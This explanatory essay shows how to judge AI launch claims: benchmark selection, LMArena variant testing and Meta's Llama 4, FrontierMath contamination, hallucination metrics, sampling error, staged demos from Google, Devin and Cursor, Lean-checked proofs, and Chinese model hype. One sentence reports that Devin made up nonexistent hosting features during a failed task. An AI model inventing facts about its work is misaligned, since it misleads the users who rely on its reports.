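Anthropic had some excuse, because OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores. Anthropic also mentioned in a footnote that Microsoft had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan, who had used all these models, thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time. The table therefore gave roughly the right ranking but greatly exaggerated the gap. A reader can catch this by checking when each rival in a table came out and whether its developer has released anything since.

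### Which tests

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o in May 2024 included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's Claude 3 announcement, and its selection also differed from the one OpenAI had chosen for GPT-4. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the missing tests. That is only a suspicion, since Anthropic had also picked its ten tests for a launch. Still, a reader can compare the list of tests with those in earlier announcements in a few minutes and see which independent scores to look for.

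An average can hide a weakness even when the developer leaves nothing out. In 2022, Google announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and said it outperformed every publicly available model on many language tasks. On MMLU, PaLM scored up to 69.6%, compared with 65% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. PaLM did better in most subject areas, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics. To illustrate with invented figures, a model that leads by 7 points on 90% of the questions and trails by 17 points on the other 10% would lead by 4.6 points overall, the same margin as PaLM's.

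Coding and mathematics mattered more than their share of the exam suggested. Chan argues that skill at coding is a good sign that a model will benefit from writing out its reasoning, and PaLM often did not benefit from doing so. Writing software is also worth more to most users than recalling historical facts. According to Chan, the general view by 2024 was that PaLM had been the weaker model for most purposes.

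OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with near-perfect scores on three tests, covering mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and cybersecurity. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, further down OpenAI's page, the model came last among those listed on Humanity's Last Exam and fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it joint first on the index, but the firm had just revised the index's tests, which may explain some of the change.

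Artificial Analysis also found that Astra scored six points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, a separately scaled test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. A company that wanted a model for office work could have upgraded because of the index score and got worse results.

### Which version: Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from the results of their matches. For two models with scores R₁ and R₂, the chance that the first wins a vote is:

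1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this score put Maverick in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the model on LMArena differed from the one people could download.

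LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

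Meta replied that it had been experimenting with different versions and denied training its models on test questions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

The word "experimental" did appear in Meta's announcement, so a careful reader had a warning. But in the same sentence, Meta used the score to praise the cost and performance of the released Maverick, although a different version had achieved it. The released model was respectable, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time. Readers could have detected the substitution by comparing the exact model name on the leaderboard with the name on the download page or price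 list.

### Private testing of many versions

Meta had tried many other versions before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million LMArena votes and found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025 alone. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test versions under false names, choose the best and keep the other scores secret.

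Picking the highest score from several variants raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so it contains some luck, and the highest of many scores will usually be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

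The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but described the result inconsistently, once as about 100 points from 10 variants and once as about 50 points from 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. By its own analysis, a developer that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and new votes would then gradually eliminate the advantage. LMArena also notes that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

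A short calculation supports LMArena's claim about how much of the gain is due to luck. The margins for the identical copies were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, as is usual, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) was about 11 points. The best of 27 equal variants will score, on average, two standard errors too high, or about 21 points. That is enough to pass several rivals on a crowded leaderboard, but a 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes against the lower-rated model.

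Luck of this kind can't easily explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. The experimental version was better at winning votes because Meta had adapted it for that purpose. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, which is true if voters' preferences match what users need. But even if they do match, the people who downloaded Maverick did not get the style that voters preferred.

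Many of the researchers who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says its rules on private testing have been public since March 2024 and allow any developer to submit as many variants as the site can handle. It did agree that when a developer has tested more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has received another 2,000 votes.

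### Which version: o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them. Most rivals solved around 2% at the time. Epoch AI tested o3 after it went on sale in April 2025 and got a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why the released model solved about a tenth of the problems in Epoch AI's test, when an earlier version had solved about a quarter in OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, it may have allowed more computation for each answer, or the difference may come from the problems, since OpenAI tested on 180 and Epoch AI on 290. The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45 and a tenth of 290 is 29, so if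 the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the released model must have failed on problems that the earlier one had solved.

The model had also changed. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI had adapted the released o3 for chat and other products, and this version did worse on ARC-AGI than the December preview. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. This suggests that test conditions mattered as well. Epoch AI later raised its token limit tenfold because models kept reaching it, so its early scores may have been too low for some models.

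OpenAI's December figure may well have been accurate for the preview, but it was a poor guide to the model customers received four months later. When a model is announced before anyone can buy it, the published figures are worth checking again on the day it goes on sale.

### Which metric: wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they invent an answer instead of declining to give one. A benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer and a guess is sometimes right.

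Artificial Analysis built a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, to separate the two. It reports accuracy alongside what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer)

The denominator leaves out questions the model got right, so the figure is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

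Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at certain effort settings, that share was only 4%. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than the Gemini models, but when it can't answer correctly, it is far more likely to give the user a false answer.

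Accuracy can also hide progress. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model's accuracy was only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 54%, for example, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions would have fallen from 46 to about 23.

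The hallucination rate is no better on its own, because a model can achieve a low rate by refusing to answer nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third on that list at 8%. Two figures that are both called hallucination rates may also measure different things. OpenAI's launch page gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, less than a tenth of the figure from Artificial Analysis. OpenAI used an internal test, and two Stanford researchers told Forlini that its technical documentation did not even give the number of questions. Both tests showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and that finding is safer to rely on than either percentage.

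### Sampling error

Benchmarks contain a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would produce a slightly different score. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

MMLU's main test set has about 14,000 questions, so a score of 87% has a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0028, or about 0.3 percentage points.

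Each score in a comparison has its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.28² + 0.28²), or 0.4 points. Claude 3 Opus led the original GPT-4 on MMLU by that much, 86.8% to 86.4%. Two equally good models would differ by at least 0.4 points about a third of the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that Claude 3 Opus is better. A lead of about 0.8 points would meet the usual standard of two standard errors.

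Paired testing can do better with the same number of questions. If both models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores and an easy set raises both, so much of the luck cancels out. Only the questions on which the models disagree affect the difference between them. Where b is the share that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is:

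√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the first model alone is right on 3.2% of the questions and the second alone on 2.8%. The lead is still 0.4 points, but its standard error falls to 0.2 points, so the result becomes borderline instead of negligible. The standard error falls further when the two models make more similar mistakes. An outsider needs each model's answers to the individual questions to calculate this, and most announcements give only totals. The Stanford tests by Mai and Liang are an exception.

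Neither formula accounts for differences in how people ran the tests. The gap between OpenAI's and Stanford's MMLU scores for GPT-4 was ten times as large as Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4.

Scores on smaller tests are less precise. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on 290 FrontierMath problems, with a standard error of 3 points, and at 19% on the 48 hardest, with a standard error of 6 points. The current version of the hardest set, Tier 4, has 41 unpublished problems.

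Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that OpenAI changed its Tier 4 figures several times around the launch. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day. These percentages match 40 of 41 problems solved for Astra, and 36, then 32, then 34 for Fable 5.1.

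The changes affect how convincing Astra's lead is. In the case most favourable to Astra, it solved every problem Fable 5.1 did and a few more. If the models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be a coin toss. The same model would solve all of them one time in eight if there were four such problems, one time in 32 if there were six, and one time in 128 if there were eight. The evidence that Astra was better at mathematics was therefore weak, then strong, then fairly good, depending on when someone read the page.

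OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some corrections helped its rival, including one that raised Fable 5.1's score on a health benchmark from 56.6% to 58.1%. Anyone quoting a launch-day score should record the date and check the page again a few days later.

### Leaked and faulty test questions

Training text can include benchmark questions and their answers, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because people discuss test questions on forums and in papers.

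One way to check whether a model has already seen a test's material in training is to write new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Because the models might have read about these flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze.

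The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the fall does not prove that Astra had memorised the old answers. OpenAI first listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on its internal version and then at 11.5%. Forlini reports that the 11.5% result came from a reasoning level customers could not buy. Even using that higher figure, Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on the new flaws, compared with 1.3 times as high on the old ones. The older test overstated how well both models could exploit new flaws and hid most of the difference between them.

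Another way to check for memorisation is to keep some questions private and compare models' scores on the private and public questions. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions, although the comparison would not reveal a leak that affected both sets.

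Keeping a benchmark's questions secret only helps if the developer does not have them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns 300 of its original problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see all but 50, which Epoch AI held back. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Access does not prove misuse, and o3's modest score in Epoch AI's test gives little sign of memorised answers, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's restraint partly on trust.

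Developers can also train a model for a test without using any of its questions. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of LMArena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. As LMArena points out, a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result still shows how a company with more of the right data could rise in one ranking without improving much elsewhere.

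Some test questions have errors, which can make a strong model look weak. In June 2026, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's questions. It corrected 135 questions and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before and after the corrections are therefore not comparable, even though both are called FrontierMath scores.

### Independent scores for GPT-6 Astra

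Outside tests can settle some of these doubts. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. ARC Prize, which makes the test, ran Astra with two scaffolds and reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With one that also preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

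The second result confirms OpenAI's figure under the conditions that produced it. Customers whose software preserves the model's reasoning can expect performance closer to that figure on similar tasks. The 62.7% score is the right one for ranking Astra against models tested only with the standard scaffold, and it was still well above the score of every other publicly released model.

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 results were less surprising. Moonshot AI, a competitor, had reported a score of 58.2% for Astra. Artificial Analysis measured 59% in one set-up and 56% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the highest and lowest of these scores differ by only about two tasks.

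## What a launch demonstration shows

A launch demonstration usually includes only a success, whereas a benchmark score also reflects a model's failures. A demonstration can establish that a system produced a certain output at least once under the conditions the company used, which may differ from the ones viewers imagine.

Six questions help a reader work out what happened:

- Did the company record the demonstration live or edit it? Cuts can hide delays and failures.
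- What did the model receive? A camera feed, a few photographs and a written description are very different inputs.
- What help did people give, such as hints, solved examples or corrections along the way?
- How many attempts did the company make, and how did it choose which to publish?
- How much did all the attempts cost, including the failures?
- Can outsiders repeat the demonstration, or at least check its output?

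### The arithmetic of takes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A company that films 20 attempts will therefore probably have a success to show, even though a customer who tries the task once will probably see the model fail.

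| Success rate per attempt | 1 take | 5 takes | 20 takes | 100 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A single attempt announced in advance is much better evidence than a recording chosen from many private attempts. A system that succeeds less than 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of succeeding on the announced attempt. If the company can make 20 attempts in private, a system that succeeds only 0.26% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing at least one success.

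Editing helps even more when a demonstration has several steps. If there are six steps and each works 70% of the time, an unbroken take would succeed only 12% of the time. But a company that films each step separately and repeats the ones that fail needs about nine short attempts on average to film all six.

### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced Gemini on 6 December 2023 with a video and the MMLU score that relied on 32 attempts per question. In the video, a presenter talks, draws and moves objects, and the model appears to watch, listen and reply in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* and Google's own account of its methods, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), describe what the model actually received.

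| Scene | What viewers saw | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | The presenter squeezes a duck, and the model works out what it is made of | A still image, then a written note that the duck squeaks |
| Cups and ball | The model follows a ball as the presenter moves three cups | The starting position in writing, two solved examples of a swap, and still images of a new swap |
| Map game | The model invents a game of guessing countries | Written rules for the game, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

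Google did disclose some editing. The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* notes that the video's description, below the "more" button, also stated that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". The model probably took much longer to respond than the video suggested, as TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* inferred.

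Neither disclosure mentioned still images or typed prompts. After Bloomberg reported on the production, Google confirmed to the BBC that it had made the demonstration by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". A spokesperson defended the video as showing "real prompts and outputs from Gemini". Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

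This defence does not address the main problem. Even if every output was genuine, viewers saw different inputs from those the model received. They therefore credited it with following live video, understanding speech, replying at conversational speed and inventing the map game, none of which it had done in the demonstration.

Other conclusions were still valid. Gemini could identify objects in still images, connect several pictures and apply a pattern from two examples to a new case. When shown the hand positions for rock, paper, scissors one at a time, it mistook the fist for someone knocking on a door, but it named the game when shown them together with a hint that this was a game. Chen also acknowledged that the cup trick did not always work, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused the model.

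The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to unlist the video, which removed it from search results but left it viewable alongside the blog post that explained how Google had made it. The division did not rule on the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

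### Devin's demonstration and later trials

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent it presented as a fully autonomous software engineer. One video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Few people could try the product at first, so outsiders had little other evidence of what it could do.

The developer Carl Brown checked the demonstration and disputed Cognition's account of it. Brown did the task in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

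After Devin went on sale, a team at the AI company Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks over a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The team could not predict which tasks would work. Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets without trouble, as the launch video would lead a viewer to expect. But it spent more than a day on a deployment that the hosting service did not support, and made up features that would have allowed it.

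An engineer at another company, Liquid AI, had a similar experience in December 2024. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that Devin succeeded fully on the simplest of ten tasks and partially on one other, at a total cost of $212.

Together, the two trials produced four full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. At launch, Cognition had also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks differed and 30 is a small sample. Still, the benchmark score was a much better guide to what to expect than the video. Even a system that succeeds 15% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

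The early trials went out of date quickly. By April 2025, the Liquid AI engineer was comparing Devin to three to five interns per engineer (*Thoughts on Devin after four months*, 2025). The limit was about five because a person still had to finish Devin's work. The product may have improved, and the engineer may have learned which tasks to give it.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, the coding company Cursor announced that hundreds of AI agents had worked for nearly a week to build a web browser, writing more than a million lines of code. In a post that got more than 6 million views, its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*).

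Cursor had published the code, so outsiders could examine it. Two days after the announcement, the developer embedding-shapes reported that the code did not compile, which means a computer could not turn it into a working program (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The developer went back through 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided a video but no build instructions and no version it had confirmed to work.

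Cursor soon fixed this. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed the new instructions on 19 January and got a working browser. Google's home page had a huge plus sign near the search button, but the pages he tried were readable and mostly correct. Anyone who stopped following the story after the first critique would have underestimated what the agents had built.

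The numbers of agents and lines of code were a poor guide to the task's difficulty. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes went on to build a simple browser in three days with one agent and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines in Cursor's. The comparison is not a fair test of many agents against one, because a person directed the single agent throughout and nobody had measured the two browsers against the same standard. Cursor had also wanted to study how agents behave together, and one of its engineers later told Willison that the company never intended the browser to be usable software.

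### Proofs that a computer can check

A valid mathematical proof shows that its theorem is true, even if the previous 999 attempts failed. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check every step.

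Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. By the next day, volunteers had completed four checks, which Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

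1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis has the right meaning. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

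Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so it matters whether the Lean statement matches the claimed theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless Lean version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

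Announcements can blur the difference between some Lean code and a complete Lean proof. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code proved one of the paper's corollaries instead of the conjecture. A reader therefore can't tell from the words "checked in Lean" alone which statement the computer checked.

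Checking a very long proof can also take more computing power than an outsider has. Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic then lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What the proofs leave open

A valid proof shows that the people and AI system behind it could solve that problem, however the company publicised it, but not how often they would solve a similar one, what that would usually cost or how much of the work people did. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with unusually detailed information on these points.

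The proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, using a model that was not on sale. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

OpenAI first set the agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on a few other problems. When about 100 agents solved a question related to Navier–Stokes about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the company moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. This selection matters when predicting how the system would do on a problem chosen in advance, though it does not weaken the proof.

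OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and an outside calculation supports this. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) valued the about 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote across all the problems at $15 million, based on the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would come to $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs could be quite different, since the model was not GPT-6 Astra and a public price includes a profit margin.

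"10,000 agents in 88 hours" also leaves out what people contributed. OpenAI's staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. They gave the agents the Euler solution, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used OpenAI's Codex to pass the most useful ideas between them. The group that found the proof had received this help.

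OpenAI decided to try the problem partly because it had heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumours turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The pair had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. The company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

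The human contribution is harder to judge for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. He had prepared for the problem since he was a student, so the proof is not evidence that a beginner could have got the same result from Claude.

### The cost of dismissing demonstrations

Someone who dismissed the Navier–Stokes result in September as publicity would have been badly prepared for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof also surprised many well-informed people who had not dismissed the earlier result. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end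 of the year. One week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Events with a 10% chance do happen, but the expected dates were wrong by many years.

Flawed demonstrations can also preview real capabilities. Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and Cursor produced a rough version three years early. The real-time conversation that Google staged in a 2023 video later became a product feature. AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026) describes a version of Gemini that accepts audio and video and can hold a live conversation. Viewers who learned how Google had made the video were right to doubt that Gemini could do this in 2023, but it would have been a mistake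 to assume that the capability was still far off.

A checked proof is much weaker evidence of ability outside mathematics. Williams suggests that a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. No program like Lean can check those tasks, so evidence has to come from repeated trials, such as the month Answer.AI spent with Devin.

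## How to judge a rival country's models

Officials and investors tend to read the headline specification of a rival country's model as a measure of the country too. Since 2021, they have judged China's position by a parameter count, then a training cost, then another parameter count. Outsiders could check very little about any of these figures at the time. Government institutes in the United States and Britain now run Chinese models themselves, which gives much better evidence, although the results depend on the tests they choose.

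### Wu Dao 2.0 and its 1.75 trillion parameters

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored research institute, presented Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. BAAI advertised the model as having 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than the previous record holder, Google's Switch Transformer. BAAI called it "the world's largest ever", as Du (2021) reported for the technology site PingWest.

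English-language coverage repeated the comparison. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described a system "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". TechRadar's headline was *China outstrips GPT-3 with even more ambitious AI language model*. Tsinghua University, where the project's leader Jie Tang was a professor, also repeated the tenfold figure. Some journalists were more careful. Du noted that the numbers give only a partial picture, and The Next Web's *China's 'Wu Dao' AI is 10X bigger than GPT-3* (2021) carried the subtitle "Size isn't everything".

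The political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023) reviewed 26 Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* and concluded that Wu Dao 2.0 was "overhyped". Reporters had described one model that could do everything from writing text to predicting protein structures, but BAAI had released a series of separate models. BAAI said the series had set records on nine international benchmarks, but it may have prompted its models differently from GPT-3, so the scores were not necessarily comparable. No paper clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders had almost nothing to assess.

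The parts that had papers were much smaller. The language model came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion. The image generator had 4 billion.

Mixture-of-experts designs had made it possible to reach very large parameter counts with relatively little compute. Four months after Wu Dao 2.0, the Chinese company Alibaba announced M6-10T, with 10 trillion parameters, or 57 times GPT-3's count. By Ding and Xiao's figures, training it took 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one fifty-seventh of GPT-3's training compute. Parameter counts could mislead observers about dense models too. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but Huawei stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, having used roughly a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

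Ding and Xiao still used parameter counts as a "rough proxy for performance" when they judged that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. Their own compute figures undermine that part of the argument. They had better evidence in Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, which set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard set of English-language tasks, with only 10 billion parameters.

Ding (2023) made a broader objection to such comparisons in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee. He distinguished a country's ability to invent technology from its ability to spread it through the economy, and argued that by the second standard China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". A record-breaking model would not change that assessment much, even if its specification were sound.

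But dismissing Wu Dao's developers because of that episode would also have been a mistake. Tang and his team created the start-up Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In June 2026, it released GLM-5.2, which US government testers judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. The famous cost figure comes from the V3 technical report, which multiplied the time spent on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price:

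2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek stated that its cost figure for V3 covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Observers also can't tell from the figure how much the company had spent on staff or on acquiring its chips.

Within those limits, the figure is plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips could have done that much computation in the reported time at about a third of their peak speed, which is typical.

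Investors reacted as if the whole process of building leading models had become cheap. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. Eighteen months later, AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) still made the mismatched comparison, contrasting DeepSeek's "cheap but powerful" model with American companies that had "poured billions into development".

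DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run was up to about ten times cheaper than comparable American ones. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the compute that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $53 million, and Anthropic spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The saving is remarkable, but it is much smaller than the factor of hundreds that comes from dividing a company's budget by $5.6 million.

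Readers also mistook the cost of training V3 for the full cost of R1. DeepSeek later said the additional training for R1 cost about $294,000, so this mistake mattered much less than leaving out research costs.

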